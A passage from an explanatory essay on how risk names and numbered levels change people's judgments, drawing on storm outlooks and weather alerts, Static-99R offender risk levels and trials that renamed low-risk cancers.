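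Adding the word "moderate" to "a level 4 of 5 risk", to make "a moderate risk (level 4 of 5)", lowered the median rating from 80 to 55. Adding "enhanced" to "level 3 of 5" raised it from 60 to 75. These are label effects, because the forecast and the number stayed the same in each pair. Each phrase had only about 200 readers, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but a drop of 25 points is large. Ratings for changing plans also fell, from a median of 80 for level 4 alone to 50 with "moderate" added.

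Budescu found that printing numbers beside the words helped readers of climate reports, perhaps because he asked them for a probability, which the number largely supplied. Krocak and colleagues asked people how worried they would be, and people apparently based their answers on the word even when the number contradicted it.

When people saw only percentages, their concern rose in the right order but was much lower. A 30% chance of a tornado corresponds to a category that many places never exceed, yet people found it about as worrying as the word "slight". Most of them presumably didn't know that 30% is very high for a tornado. The experiment also gave the chance "at your location", whereas the real forecast gives the chance within 25 miles, an area of nearly 2,000 square miles. People who understood the real figure might therefore have been even less worried. Krocak and colleagues leave open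 whether it is better for people's concern to match the probability or for more people to act.

Combining words with percentages also helped some people more than others. People who were good with numbers rated the three categories 10, 19 and 28, in the right order. People who were less good with numbers rated them 19, 50 and 50. Some of these groups were small, but if the pattern holds, adding a percentage would be least helpful to the people who find the words most confusing.

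### Can five words work?

Colours may help people rank the warning words correctly where numbers do not. In *An Examination of the SPC's Convective Outlook Products and Risk Category System* (Williams, Grundstein and So, 2022), college students ranked the words alone and then with their colours. Two-thirds did better with the colours, and almost 40% of all the students improved enough to match the official order. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend that forecasters keep using words, colours and numbers together.

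The tasks were different, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that the words make the numbers less useful. A student who has all five words and colours at once can use the colours to sort the words, but a person who hears only that tonight's risk is "moderate" has no other words to compare it with. Krocak and colleagues did not test colours, so a single forecast in red might still have worked better than the word alone.

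Williams and colleagues also asked a representative sample of Americans about the words that forecasters commonly use for risk. The words fell into only three groups: low, medium and high. If that is right, people will not distinguish five levels, whichever five words are chosen. The storm outlook scale had three named categories before 2014, and the task force on terror alerts had also wanted three. But emergency managers needed the extra detail and had asked for it. Numbers can provide it without making people guess the order.

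In interviews, some members of the public thought a storm outlook's category meant how likely storms were, while others thought it meant how violent they would be. Numbering the levels would not clear this up, because "level 4" could just as easily refer to either.

A warning level that stays the same for years needs a different remedy from warning words whose order is unclear. Calling a terror alert "Level 3 of 5" would have made its rank clear, but after several years without change, people would have learned no more from it than from "Elevated." An expiry date would not help with the storm outlook words, because forecasters already issue a new outlook every day.

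### What forecasters have changed since

In *The National Weather Service Storm Prediction Center's Convective Outlook* (2021), Krocak, Ernst and colleagues reviewed nine studies with a senior scientist at the centre. They found a clear consensus that the public did not understand the outlook's category names, and called numbered levels a promising replacement, but advised more research before any change. Emergency managers tend to act when their area reaches the Enhanced category, and television stations and school districts have policies that use the categories, so renaming them would mean that many organisations had to rewrite their rules. Some broadcasters had already begun saying "Level 3" on air on their own initiative.

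The centre has kept the five words, but in March 2026 it added separate information about how violent the storms would be if they formed. Its old maps could show only whether there was at least a 10% chance of especially severe weather. *Investigating How NWS Meteorologists, Emergency Managers, and the Public Interpret Conditional Intensity*, by Ernst, Fellman and colleagues, gives an example from 19 April 2023, when more than a dozen tornadoes followed a forecast that gave parts of central Oklahoma only a Slight risk, with a 5% chance of tornadoes. Forecasters knew that any storm that did form could be dangerous and wrote this in the accompanying text, but they could not show the tornado threat on the map.

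Forecasters now mark such areas with one of three "Conditional Intensity Groups", which the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-11* (2026) labels CIG1, CIG2 and CIG3. In early trials the centre had described the levels with words such as "possible" and "expected". People interpret those words in widely different ways, so numbers are an improvement. Separating likelihood from intensity should also help people who had confused the two.

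But the new numbers can also cause confusion. FOX Weather's *NOAA's Storm Prediction Center debuts revamp to severe weather outlooks this season* (2026) calls the five risk categories Levels 1 to 5 and the tornado intensity groups Levels 1 to 3. "Level 3" could therefore mean either an Enhanced risk, which is the middle of the first scale, or the most violent tornadoes, which are the top of the second. Anthropic's policy had the same problem when it used similar numbers for models and safeguards.

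FOX Weather also assured its readers that the five-level scale was not changing. The names stayed the same, but the rules for assigning them changed, according to Newser's *Weather Service Has Updated How It's IDing Storms* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report. A day that was once Slight may now be Enhanced if an isolated but very powerful tornado is possible, and a large group of weaker storms may no longer lead to a higher category. Unlike the astronomers, who changed their words but kept their calculations, the forecasters changed what the categories mean, so this year's Enhanced days are not directly comparable with last year's.

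### "Watch", "warning" and "advisory"

The National Weather Service has been bolder with its other set of names, the headlines on its alerts for snow, floods, heat and other hazards. The National Weather Service's *A Haz Simp Revamp decision has been made!* explains the three main terms, which do not form a single order:

| | Possible | Happening or about to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens life or property | Watch | Warning |
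| Less serious | None | Advisory |

A warning is more certain than a watch and more serious than an advisory. A watch and an advisory are harder to rank, because a watch is about a more dangerous event that may never happen. The National Weather Service's research found that people often confused the two, and traced much of the confusion about its alerts to the word "advisory".

In November 2020 the National Weather Service's leaders decided to drop "advisory" from most headlines and describe the hazard instead. *Advisory & Special Weather Statement transitioning to plain language* gives the example "SNOW: Hazardous travel in snow and blowing snow from 9AM to 8PM". "Watch" and "warning" will stay, with the same criteria as before. The new headlines don't rank hazards, but readers learn from them what will happen and when it will end, much as they were meant to from the terror alerts of 2011.

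The service has twice postponed the earliest date for the change, from 2024 to 2025 and then to 2026, because other organisations needed time to adapt their software and policies. On 1 September 2026, the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-62* (2026) still referred to "watches, warnings, and advisories". The service has made some smaller changes. In October 2024 it renamed its wind chill watches and warnings "extreme cold", as WYDaily's *National Weather Service Revises Watches, Warnings and Advisories for Cold* (2024) reported, and it also planned to change "excessive heat" to "extreme heat".

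Some advisories will keep their name, including those for tropical cyclones and space weather. The Small Craft Advisory, for boats, is due to become a warning instead of getting a plain headline. Sailors would then see a stronger word for the same wind and waves. Some who would previously have gone out might stay in harbour. But if warnings appear on many ordinary windy days, sailors may learn to ignore them, as Americans did with "Elevated".

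## "High risk" offenders and the move to numbered levels

Psychologists and probation officers use warning words like those in storm outlooks and terror alerts when they report that an offender has a "low", "moderate" or "high" risk of committing another crime. In 2017, researchers proposed five numbered levels that were supposed to mean the same thing whichever test an assessor used.

Criminal justice agencies in all 50 US states assess offenders' risks and needs, according to the CSG Justice Center, a policy organisation that helped produce the new levels. The policies that guide these assessments are inconsistent and sometimes missing. Blais, Babchishin and Hanson (2021) explain in *Improving Our Risk Communication* that the results inform decisions about where to hold prisoners, whether to detain someone indefinitely and how to supervise people after release. Decision-makers give the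 results a lot of weight, so a misunderstood word could lead them to detain someone for years unnecessarily or release someone dangerous.

### From a score to "high risk"

One widely used test, the Static-99R, estimates how likely a man with a sexual offence on his record is to be charged with or convicted of another. The assessor answers ten questions about his age, history and victims, then adds up the points. Suppose a man leaves prison at 30 (1 point), has never lived with a partner for two years (1) and has one earlier conviction for a sexual offence (1). His victim was male (1), unrelated to him (1) and a stranger (1). He scores 6. If he left prison at 62 with everything else the same, his age would subtract three points instead of adding one, and he would score 2.

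On the *STATIC-99R Coding Form*, an older score sheet, scores up to 1 are labeled "Low", 2 and 3 are "Moderate-Low", 4 and 5 are "Moderate-High", and 6 or more is "High". The 30-year-old man is therefore "High" and the 62-year-old man is "Moderate-Low".

The test is moderately good at ranking people. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021), the developers' guide for assessors, reports that a randomly chosen man who reoffended will have a higher score than one who did not about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

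### Disagreement among clinicians and among tests

Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008) surveyed 60 forensic clinicians for *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?* and found that they disagreed about what terms such as "high risk" meant. The clinicians' verbal estimates for one group of violent offenders also shifted when they compared it with another group, so "high" partly meant high relative to the other group. Adding a verbal term to a numerical probability did not change their decisions in hypothetical cases.

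Different tests can also put the same person in different categories. Blais and colleagues describe a comparison of five tests on 468 men at a clinic for sexual offending. Fewer than 5% of the men were rated high risk on all five tests or low risk on all five. At a forensic psychiatric facility, pairs of tests gave the same category between 23% and 71% of the time, depending on the pair.

The researchers at the clinic had compared percentile ranks, which show where a man stands relative to others. The tests ranked the men differently, so differences in wording can't explain the result. Better names could remove only the disagreement that comes from each test having its own words and thresholds.

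### One man, three descriptions

Jurors usually have less experience with these tests than clinicians, and they may have to decide whether a man is dangerous enough to detain. In 2014 Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues recruited 211 people who had reported for jury duty in an American city. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* summarises their experiment. Everyone read a short explanation of the Static-99R and a description of a "Mr. Donaldson" and his crimes. His score was either 1 or 6, and the researchers described it in one of three ways.

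| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 | Difference in how risky readers thought he was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | "Low" | "High" | Clear |
| Comparison | Three-quarters the reoffending rate of the typical sex offender | 2.91 times that rate | Small, not statistically significant |
| Five-year rate | 9.4% of men with this score rearrested for a sexual offence | 31.2% rearrested | Almost none |

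Participants rated how likely Mr. Donaldson was to reoffend, how dangerous he was and whether he needed the strictest supervision, each on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers combined the three answers into one rating, according to Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports*. Changing the risk label from "Low" to "High" affected this combined rating, but more than tripling the reoffending rate hardly did.

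This is good evidence that names help people use a score, as the experiments with labelled health graphs also suggested. But the effect was clearer for "High" than for "Low". People who read "High" gave Mr. Donaldson higher risk ratings than those who read either kind of number for the same score. For a score of 1, people who read "Low" gave the lowest ratings, but the difference was not significant. Those who read "Low" also tended to consider the test result unimportant.

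Participants' expectations probably explain much of this. Across all versions, 95% thought Mr. Donaldson would commit another sexual offence within five years. In earlier research, 75% to 80% of laypeople believed that sexual offenders would reoffend, but a review of many studies put the actual rate at about 11.5%. A reader who already expects reoffending will accept "High" more readily than "Low". Nearly 80% of those who read that his rate was three-quarters of the typical offender's still said he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend.

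People who read "High" had no percentage to compare it with, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the name. Each version also had only about 35 readers, too few to detect small differences. The developers' workbook, which also draws on later research, reports that people tend to think the risk is highest when they are given categories or comparisons and lowest when they are given percentages, and that giving all three together may best help readers tell offenders apart. *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message*, which adapted Varela's experiment, found that the reader's personality also mattered.

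Expert witnesses can take advantage of these differences. In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015) surveyed 109 experts who assess people for possible detention as "sexually violent predators", and found that they reported scores differently depending on which side they usually worked for. The workbook tells assessors not to pick figures that push readers towards a conclusion, and to consider reporting all the figures. Varela and colleagues raise a related concern that a clinician who uses the category "high risk" may be implicitly recommending a decision to the court.

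### The Five-Level System

In *A Five-Level Risk and Needs System*, Hanson, Bourgon and colleagues (2017) set out to standardise the terms that prisons and probation services use. They define the levels first, then assign each test's scores to them. Each level has an expected rate of reoffending and a profile of the person's "criminogenic needs", meaning problems linked to crime, such as drug abuse or friends who break the law.

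| Level | Expected to reoffend within two years, with any crime | Typical needs |
|---|---|---|
| I | Under 5% | Few or none |
| II | 5% to under 30% | One or two |
| III | 30% to 49% | Several |
| IV | 50% to 84% | Many, and severe |
| V | 85% or more | Most of the major ones, severe and long-standing |

The system also recommends a response for each level. Someone at Level III should have considerable monitoring and 100 to 200 hours of treatment, after which the designers expect the person to move down to Level II. A probation officer can look up what to do for someone at Level III instead of having to guess from the word "moderate." Minnesota's *Supervision Standards Table* (2026) cites the system, so it has had some influence on practice.

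### Fitting the levels to the Static-99R

The designers wrote the levels for crime in general, but the Static-99R predicts only sexual offences, which are much rarer. Hanson, Babchishin and colleagues (2017) therefore had to adapt the levels in *Communicating the Results of Criterion Referenced Prediction Measures*. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* (Hogan and Olver, 2021) describes how they did it, using records of 2,395 men.

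They set Level III first, widening it around the median score of 2 until it held about half the men, which gave scores of 1 to 3. They reserved Level I for men no more likely to commit a sexual offence than people with a criminal record but no history of sexual offending, which meant a rate of 2% or less over five years. Scores of −3 and −2 met that standard. Level II took the scores in between, −1 and 0.

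The top level was harder to apply because no group of men was close to certain to reoffend. The workbook defines Level V for sexual offending as a rate above 85% over five years, but the highest five-year estimate it gives for any Static-99R score is 49%. The developers therefore left Level V empty and divided Level IV in two. Men at IVa reoffend at about twice the average rate, and men at IVb at three to four times the average.

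Anthropic's higher safety levels were empty because the company had not fully defined them. Level V is defined, but no score on this test meets the definition, which means that even the worst scores do not make a new sexual offence nearly certain. A juror who hears only "Level IVb" will not learn this, and may not realise that IVb is the highest level the test can give.

| Score | Old name | New name | Estimated five-year rate of sexual reoffending |
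|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −2 | Low | Level I, very low risk | 0.7% to 1.1% |
| −1, 0 | Low | Level II, below average risk | 1.6% to 2.2% |
| 1 | Low | Level III, average risk | 3.2% |
| 2, 3 | Moderate-Low | Level III, average risk | 4.6% to 6.5% |
| 4, 5 | Moderate-High | Level IVa, above average risk | 9.2% to 12.8% |
| 6 or more | High | Level IVb, well above average risk | 17.6% and upwards |

The rates come from a statistical model fitted to the records of 7,244 men, 483 of whom faced a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence. They leave out offences that nobody reported. They are also newer than the levels, and the thresholds have not changed to match. A score of −1 now has a rate of 1.6%, which would meet the 2% limit for Level I, but the score remains in Level II.

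### What happened to scores of 6 and 1

The 30-year-old man who scored 6 used to be rated "High" and is now at "Level IVb", or "well above average risk". About 18 in 100 men with his score face a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence within five years, and the projected figure over 20 years is 31 in 100. "High" is defensible, since he is 3.8 times as likely to reoffend as a man with the median score, but many people would be surprised to learn that most "high risk" men are not caught reoffending.

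The estimate for a score of 6 has changed over time and depends on the group. Palo Alto University's *Can Evaluators Be Confident in the Relative Risk Differences* reports that it was 20.5% before the latest update reduced it to 17.6%. For groups that officials had already selected as having high risk or needs, the workbook gives 25.7%. Varela and colleagues used an older figure for such groups, 31.2%. A category name can stay the same through these revisions, which is convenient, but anyone who sees only the name won't know the estimate has changed.

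A score of 1 went from "Low" to "average". Both names can be right, because 3.2% is a low probability and the score is close to the middle for men with sexual offences. But the developers moved a threshold as well as changing the names. If Varela's Mr. Donaldson had his score of 1 reported today, jurors would read that his risk was average.

The change could affect decisions about offenders. Hogan and Olver describe a study at a publicly funded outpatient clinic that combined the Static-99R with a second test. The old scheme put 45% of the people in the study in the lowest of five categories, and the new levels put them in Level III with the same scores. Probation officers had referred many of them to help decide whether to require treatment, supervise them more closely or impose restrictions. The old category may have understated their risk, or the new one may overstate it, and the study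 could not determine which.

### Whether tests now agree

The new levels were meant to make tests agree more often, and how much they improve agreement depends on which tests researchers compare. Hanson and colleagues found that the Static-99R and a sister test, the Static-2002R, placed 72% of men in the same category under the new levels, up from 51%. This is a large gain, but the same team developed both tests.

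Kroner and Derrick (2022), in *The Council of State Governments Justice Center Approach to Increasing Risk-Level Consistency*, found a much smaller increase in agreement, 4% to 5%, when they compared the five levels with categories based on percentiles. They used an established test of general reoffending and two tests they had created for the study. Percentile categories were harder to improve on because they are already a common standard, while Hanson and colleagues compared the levels with each test's original categories.

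Hogan and Olver compared the Static-99R with the Violence Risk Scale–Sexual Offense version (VRS-SO), which also uses the five levels, in 1,404 men from treatment programmes in Canadian and New Zealand prisons. Because the Static-99R relies mostly on a man's past, they compared it with the part of the VRS-SO that rates 17 problems he could change, such as attitudes that support offending. The two measures put only 35% of the men at the same level and 18% at least two levels apart. Assigning levels at random, while keeping each measure's totals for each level, would have produced about 26% agreement.

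That is a severe test of the system, because the two instruments should disagree about a man who has a long record but has made real progress in treatment. Olver also helped to create the VRS-SO. But its two halves, one about the past and the other about changeable problems, agreed only 38% of the time. Two assessors would often be measuring different things, but a judge who reads "Level III" in both reports would naturally conclude that they confirm each other, and a judge who reads "Level II" and "Level IVa" might conclude that one assessor had made a mistake.

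### What a level still leaves unclear

Supporters of the system have compared the old risk words to 17th-century thermometers, whose makers each used a different scale. Hogan and Olver reply that scientists solved that problem by finding fixed points, such as the temperatures at which known substances melt and boil, not by giving a shared name to, say, the top 15% of every thermometer's range. Reoffending has no obvious equivalent, since the rate depends on how many victims report crimes and how the police respond.

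The thresholds also follow different rules. Level I on the Static-99R is based on a reoffending rate of 2% or less, but on the VRS-SO it is the lowest 5% of scores in a group of treated men. The general system and the version for sexual offending differ even more. "Level III" in the general system means a 30% to 49% chance of committing any crime within two years, while in the version for sexual offending it means roughly a 3% to 7% chance of a sexual offence within five years. The same man could correctly be rated "Level III" under both, and a reader who knew only the general definition would think him several times more likely to commit another sexual offence than he is.

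Hogan and Olver criticise the profiles most sharply. Men who scored in Level I on the Static-99R should have had few needs or none, but on average they had perhaps one or two fewer than men in Level III. Those in Level III had anywhere from about one need to all 17. The Static-99R does not measure needs, so a report that uses it to assign a man's level and then adds the standard description of that level may describe problems he doesn't have. He could end up in a programme for anger or addiction because of his age and criminal record.

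Blais and colleagues had better results with a test of general reoffending. Among 1,081 people with a history of sexual offending, the profiles mostly fitted at Levels II, III and IV, but people at Level I again had more needs than the system describes. Hogan and Olver suggest using the levels only as statistical labels when a test relies mainly on past facts, and measuring needs separately. They also propose separate sets of labels for different kinds of test and offence. Separate labels would be more accurate but would give up much of the common language the system was created to provide.

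### "Well above average"

The developers knew that verbal labels could undo some of their work. The workbook warns of the "biases, heuristics, and emotional reactions" that come with such labels and encourages assessors to write "Level I" instead of, or in addition to, "very low risk". But it still supplies the labels because assessors tend to prefer them, and its sample reports print them beside the numbers. When researchers added "moderate" to "level 4 of 5" in a storm forecast, people's concern fell sharply, so a word may still influence readers even when the number is printed beside it.

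"Above average" improves on "High" in one respect, because it makes clear that the risk is being compared with something. In the workbook, the comparison is with the average for men charged with or convicted of sexual offences. Jurors who believe that three-quarters of such men reoffend will substitute their own average, and for them "well above average" could suggest near certainty. For a man who scores 1, "Average" could be worse than "Low", since jurors may take it to mean that he will probably reoffend. Varela's experiment can't settle this because it used the old words, but the same design would work with the new ones.

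Local agencies could also bring back the label "high". For agencies that need three levels instead of five, the workbook recommends merging the bottom two and the top two. The merged top level would start at a score of 4 and include about 26% of men, compared with about 8% in the old "High" category. If an agency called this level "high risk", the label would apply to a man with a 9% chance of reoffending within five years, about half the chance at which the label used to start. The workbook advises agencies that create their own levels to choose different words and define them in every report.

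A man's Static-99R score stays the same after his release, but assessors can use a chart in the workbook to lower his level after long periods in the community without a new sexual offence. Most men at Level IVb are expected to reach Level III after 10 to 15 years. A conviction for a nonsexual crime, such as theft, delays this reduction by 3.3 years. An assessor who copies "High" or "Level IVb" from an old report without checking the date will therefore give some men a label that no longer fits.

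## Low-risk cancer: trials that change only the name

The experiment with Mr. Donaldson could not isolate the effect of the word "High", but medical researchers have isolated the effect of a name in trials. They describe the same condition and treatments to everyone and randomly assign the name each person sees.

Many of these trials concern slow-growing conditions with "cancer" or "carcinoma" in their names, because doctors disagree about whether the names should change.

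### Why some doctors want to drop the word

Screening finds many growths that would never have harmed the person. The mildest prostate growths that pathologists call cancer are Grade Group 1. A growth purely of this grade can't cause symptoms or spread, according to UCLA Health's *Should lowest-risk prostate ‘cancer’ still be called cancer?*, and guidelines recommend monitoring for nearly all men who have one. Yet up to 40% of American men with this diagnosis get treatment, which can cause lasting urinary, bowel and sexual problems. Patients can also lose access to life insurance. In Fernandez (2024), *Why Some Prostate Cancers Shouldn’t Be Called ‘Cancer’*, the urologist Matthew Cooperberg argues that a different name would spare men needless treatment and anxiety, although they would still need monitoring.

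Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is a similar condition of the breast, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. About 20% of cases progress to invasive cancer. Gram, Manso and colleagues (2023), in *The long-term psychosocial consequences of screen-detected ductal carcinoma in situ*, put the risk of dying from breast cancer within 20 years at about 3.5% after DCIS and about 30% after invasive cancer. They followed Danish women with either diagnosis and found no significant difference in distress between the two groups during the first six months.

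That suggests the women were reacting to the word, but the evidence is weak. Only 23 of them had DCIS, and at 18 months the women with invasive cancer were significantly worse off on several measures, including anxiety. Women with DCIS also usually have surgery, which is distressing whatever the condition is called.

### One breast condition under three names

In 2013 Omer and colleagues asked 394 women who had never had breast cancer to imagine a diagnosis of DCIS and choose a treatment. The ASCO Post summarises the study in *Description of Ductal Carcinoma In Situ Affects Reported Treatment Preferences*, and Nickel, Barratt and colleagues give the full figures in *Words do matter* (2017), a review of experiments on medical names.

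| Name for DCIS | Surgery | Medication | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninvasive breast cancer | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Breast lesion | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| Abnormal cells | 31% | 21% | 48% |

Each woman chose three times, once under each name, so she could compare the names and may have felt that her answers ought to differ. A later study of thyroid cancer suggests that this matters. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* (Xanthos, 2026) describes how 550 Australian adults judged one thyroid condition under three names. Across all their answers, about 20% chose to have the whole thyroid removed under "papillary thyroid cancer" and about 11% under either milder name. When the researchers counted only each person's first answer and included partial removal, 32% chose surgery under "cancer", 24% under "papillary lesion" and 27% under "abnormal cells", and those differences could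 be due to chance. The analyses counted different operations, so they aren't directly comparable, but only the second resembles the position of a real patient, who normally hears one name.

The order of the names can matter too. McCaffery and colleagues gave 269 Australian women one name for DCIS and then switched it. Among women who first read "abnormal cells", the share who preferred treatment rose from 33% to 45% when the name became "pre-invasive breast cancer cells". Among those who saw the names in the opposite order, the share hardly changed, from 40% to 41%, so removing the word "cancer" did not reassure women who had already read it. If real patients behave the same way, a new name will help people diagnosed after the change more than people who know the old one.

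Nickel and colleagues found only seven studies of this kind, all using hypothetical diagnoses. Three concerned DCIS, and the others covered acid reflux in babies, eye infections, a hormonal disorder and broken bones. More medical or precise names generally led people to prefer more invasive care, feel more anxious or think the condition more serious. "Medical" is a loose description, since the review's list of medicalised terms includes "pink eye", the everyday name most Americans use for the infection.

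Two of the studies also varied what parents learned about the treatment, and both found that a disease name can stop people from using information they have just read. Parents who read that a drug would not help their baby's reflux lost interest in it if the doctor in the story had called the condition "this problem", but not if the doctor had called it "GERD" (gastro-oesophageal reflux disease). In the other study, the name "pink eye" had the same effect on parents' use of information about antibiotics.

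Whether it is good for fewer people to choose treatment depends on the condition. *Labels, Language, and Other Strategies to Improve Communication* (Lyons, Chaput and colleagues, 2025) explains that guidelines still recommend surgery for DCIS because trials have not yet established that monitoring is safe. A woman who turned down surgery because her doctor said "abnormal cells" would be going against medical advice. For the mildest prostate growths, guidelines already favour monitoring, so a name that makes treatment less appealing would bring patients' choices closer to what doctors recommend.

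### The prostate trials

The most informative trials tested names and information together. Bell, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of diagnostic labels and management benefit to harms information*, ran two of them online in Australia between April and June 2024. One analysed answers from 1,340 men aged 50 or over who had never had prostate cancer, and the other from 1,435 women whose male partners met the same criteria.

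Participants imagined a visit to a family doctor after a biopsy. The men imagined their own diagnosis and the women imagined their partner's. A computer assigned each person at random to one of three names:

- low-risk prostate cancer, Gleason Group 1
- low-risk prostate neoplasm
- low-risk prostate lesion

"Neoplasm" is a medical word for an abnormal growth, and "lesion" can mean almost any damaged or abnormal tissue. Every name included "low-risk", so even people who read "cancer" had some reassurance. The first name also included a grade, which the other two lacked, so the names in the trials differed slightly more than they had to.

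The computer also assigned each person to receive brief or full information. Everyone read descriptions of four options: surgery to remove the prostate, radiation, active surveillance with blood tests, scans and biopsies, or monitoring by blood tests alone. People given full information also saw charts showing how often each option led to erection, bladder or bowel problems, and how often the disease had spread to distant parts of the body after 15 years.

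The main question was whether people preferred one of the two treatments meant to cure the disease, surgery or radiation.

| Who answered, and what they read | "Cancer" | "Neoplasm" | "Lesion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, brief information | 27.4% | 20.8% | 15.8% |
| Women, full information | 17.1% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| Men, brief information | 16.5% | 12.6% | 14.3% |
| Men, full information | 12.5% | 7.3% | 15.3% |

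### Why the effect depended on the information

Among women given brief information, calling the condition a "lesion" instead of "cancer" lowered the share who wanted curative treatment by 11.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 4.3 to 18.9 points, so the name very probably made a difference. Among women given full information, the share was 1.4 points higher with "lesion" than with "cancer", but that difference could easily be due to chance.

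Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the name depends on the information. No single figure can therefore describe the name's effect. Averaging the two groups of women would suggest that "lesion" lowers the demand for treatment by about five points, which is too low for women who know little and too high for women who have seen the charts. Both trials showed an interaction (P = 0.009 for women and P = 0.02 for men).

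People probably use a name as a clue when they have little other information. A woman who has read only a short description has to guess how dangerous the condition is, and "cancer" suggests that it is very dangerous. Once she has seen how often the disease spreads, she has less reason to rely on the name. Full information lowered the share choosing treatment by 10.3 percentage points among women who read "cancer" but did not lower it among those who read "lesion", perhaps because they were less worried to begin with.

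Bell and colleagues suggest that some people took "lesion" as a euphemism for cancer or did not understand it. The charts could have encouraged the first reading, since they showed that this mild-sounding condition can spread.

Information doesn't always weaken a name's effect. Parents who read "GERD" or "pink eye" ignored information that a drug would not work, and Americans who read "a moderate risk (level 4 of 5)" worried less than those who saw the number alone. The prostate charts perhaps weakened the name's effect because they showed the consequences of each choice, including side effects that people want to avoid, while "level 4 of 5" gives only a rank.

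### Small effects among men

The effects of the names on men were small and uncertain. With brief information, "neoplasm" lowered the share choosing curative treatment by 3.9 percentage points and "lesion" lowered it by 2.2, but both confidence intervals included zero. With full information, "neoplasm" lowered the share by 5.2 points and "lesion" raised it by 2.8, but these results were also inconclusive.

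Few men wanted curative treatment under any name, so a milder name could not reduce the number much. When planning the trials, the researchers expected 30% of men to choose it under the name "cancer", but only 16.5% of those given that name and brief information did. Half of all the men preferred blood tests alone, an option that earlier studies had not offered. The researchers also assumed that the effect of the name would not depend on the information given, and recruited enough people to compare the three names but not the six combinations of name and information, which had only 214 to 232 men each.

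Men and women may not differ as much as the table suggests. The women were deciding for someone else, and the researchers recruited them separately. A man deciding for his wife might also lean towards treatment.

Bell and colleagues recommend considering "neoplasm" as the new name and giving patients clear information. Their strongest evidence is that the share choosing curative treatment was lower with "neoplasm" and full information than with "cancer" and brief information, by 9.2 percentage points among men and 12.6 among women. Among women, giving full information but keeping the name "cancer" accounts for 10.3 of the 12.6 points, and changing the name to "neoplasm" adds only 2.3. Among men, the information accounts for 4 points and the name for 5.2. Xanthos notes that the effect of "neoplasm" was uncertain wherever the information stayed the same. The case for better information is therefore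 stronger than the case for the word "neoplasm", at least among women.

### Almost no effect on anxiety

In the prostate trials, changing the name alone hardly reduced anxiety, although supporters of renaming often say it would. Participants rated their anxiety about the diagnosis from 1 to 10. With brief information, women averaged 6.3 when it was called "cancer" and 6.0 when it was called "lesion", and men averaged about 5.0 and 4.7. Both differences could be due to chance. Men were no less anxious about a "neoplasm" than about a "cancer".

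Women who had both "neoplasm" and full information averaged about 5.5, clearly lower than 6.3, but full information under the old name had already lowered the average to about 5.8. So "lesion" changed what women with brief information wanted to do without making them noticeably calmer, much as phrases about climate change altered readers' views of scientific agreement but not their concern.

The result may not hold for every disease. Bell, Wu and colleagues, in *Alternative diagnostic labels for melanoma in-situ*, ran a similar experiment with 1,655 Australian adults on an early skin cancer that a doctor had already removed completely. Calling it "low risk melanocytic neoplasm" instead of "melanoma in situ" reduced anxiety and the share who wanted a further operation. "Melanoma" may be a more frightening word than "low-risk prostate cancer", or people may find it easier to stop worrying about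 a cancer that has already been removed.

### What an imagined diagnosis leaves out

All these participants were healthy people answering questions on a screen. A real patient has days or weeks to think, talks to a doctor who may recommend an option, and has to live with any side effects. The effect of a label could shrink during those conversations, or grow if the patient is too frightened to take in the charts. The prostate trials recruited people from a market research company's panel, and most lived in major cities. Monitoring is already common in Australia, so the names might have more effect in a country where most men expect surgery.

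The charts were based on results from two older trials, which probably exaggerate how likely the disease is to spread today. With more accurate charts, even more people might have chosen monitoring.

Patients' treatment choices have changed a great deal even though the cancer has not been renamed. UCSF's *For Early Prostate Cancer ‘Active Surveillance’ Is Now #1 Choice* (2026) reports that the number of patients with low- and intermediate-risk prostate cancer who choose surveillance has tripled to quadrupled over 20 years. In *Dr. Catalona’s opinion on the debate about renaming Gleason grade group 1*, the urologist William Catalona argues against renaming on the grounds that overtreatment is already diminishing as surveillance spreads. He is right that the old name has not prevented progress, but the trend can't show whether progress would have been faster with a milder one.

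### Would patients skip their check-ups?

The main objection to renaming is that people who hear they don't have cancer may stop going to checkups, which could be dangerous because a biopsy samples only part of the prostate and some growths become more serious. *Precision Diagnostics in Prostate Cancer* cites a study of 2,155 men under active surveillance. Within ten years only 0.1% died of prostate cancer, but about 43% had a later biopsy that changed the grade, and 49% eventually had treatment. That low death rate was among men whom doctors were watching closely. Case Western Reserve University's *Low-Grade Prostate Cancers Aren't Always Low Risk* adds that about one in six men with the lowest grade on biopsy may be at higher risk than the grade suggests.

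The prostate trials can't resolve this objection, because none of the four options was to go without medical care. In the melanoma experiment, most people still preferred check-ups every six months, whichever name they were given. That is mildly reassuring, but some people who prefer regular check-ups might not attend them.

Using a mathematical model, Andrew Vickers and colleagues estimated that renaming Grade Group 1 in the United States could cause about 452 extra deaths a year among men who gave up monitoring, but prevent about 2,835 because more men would agree to screening if they were less afraid of needless treatment. According to UCLA Health, the model still predicted fewer deaths overall when the researchers assumed that more patients would abandon monitoring or that screening would increase less.

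Nearly all of the benefit depends on men who have not yet been tested. The prostate trials began after a biopsy, so they provide no evidence about whether a new name would bring more men in for screening. JAMA Network's *Prostate cancer mortality after relabeling low-grade prostate cancer as precancerous* challenges opponents to argue that the effect on screening would be close to zero, or that other harms outweigh the lives saved. An effect close to zero is quite possible, since many men deciding about a blood test have probably never heard of Grade Group 1. But at least one prominent sceptic was impressed by the model. The surgeon Peter Carroll once opposed renaming because he feared patients would skip surveillance, Wolinsky writes in *'Threading the Clinical Needle' on Gleason 6/GG1*, and he is now a co-author of the model.

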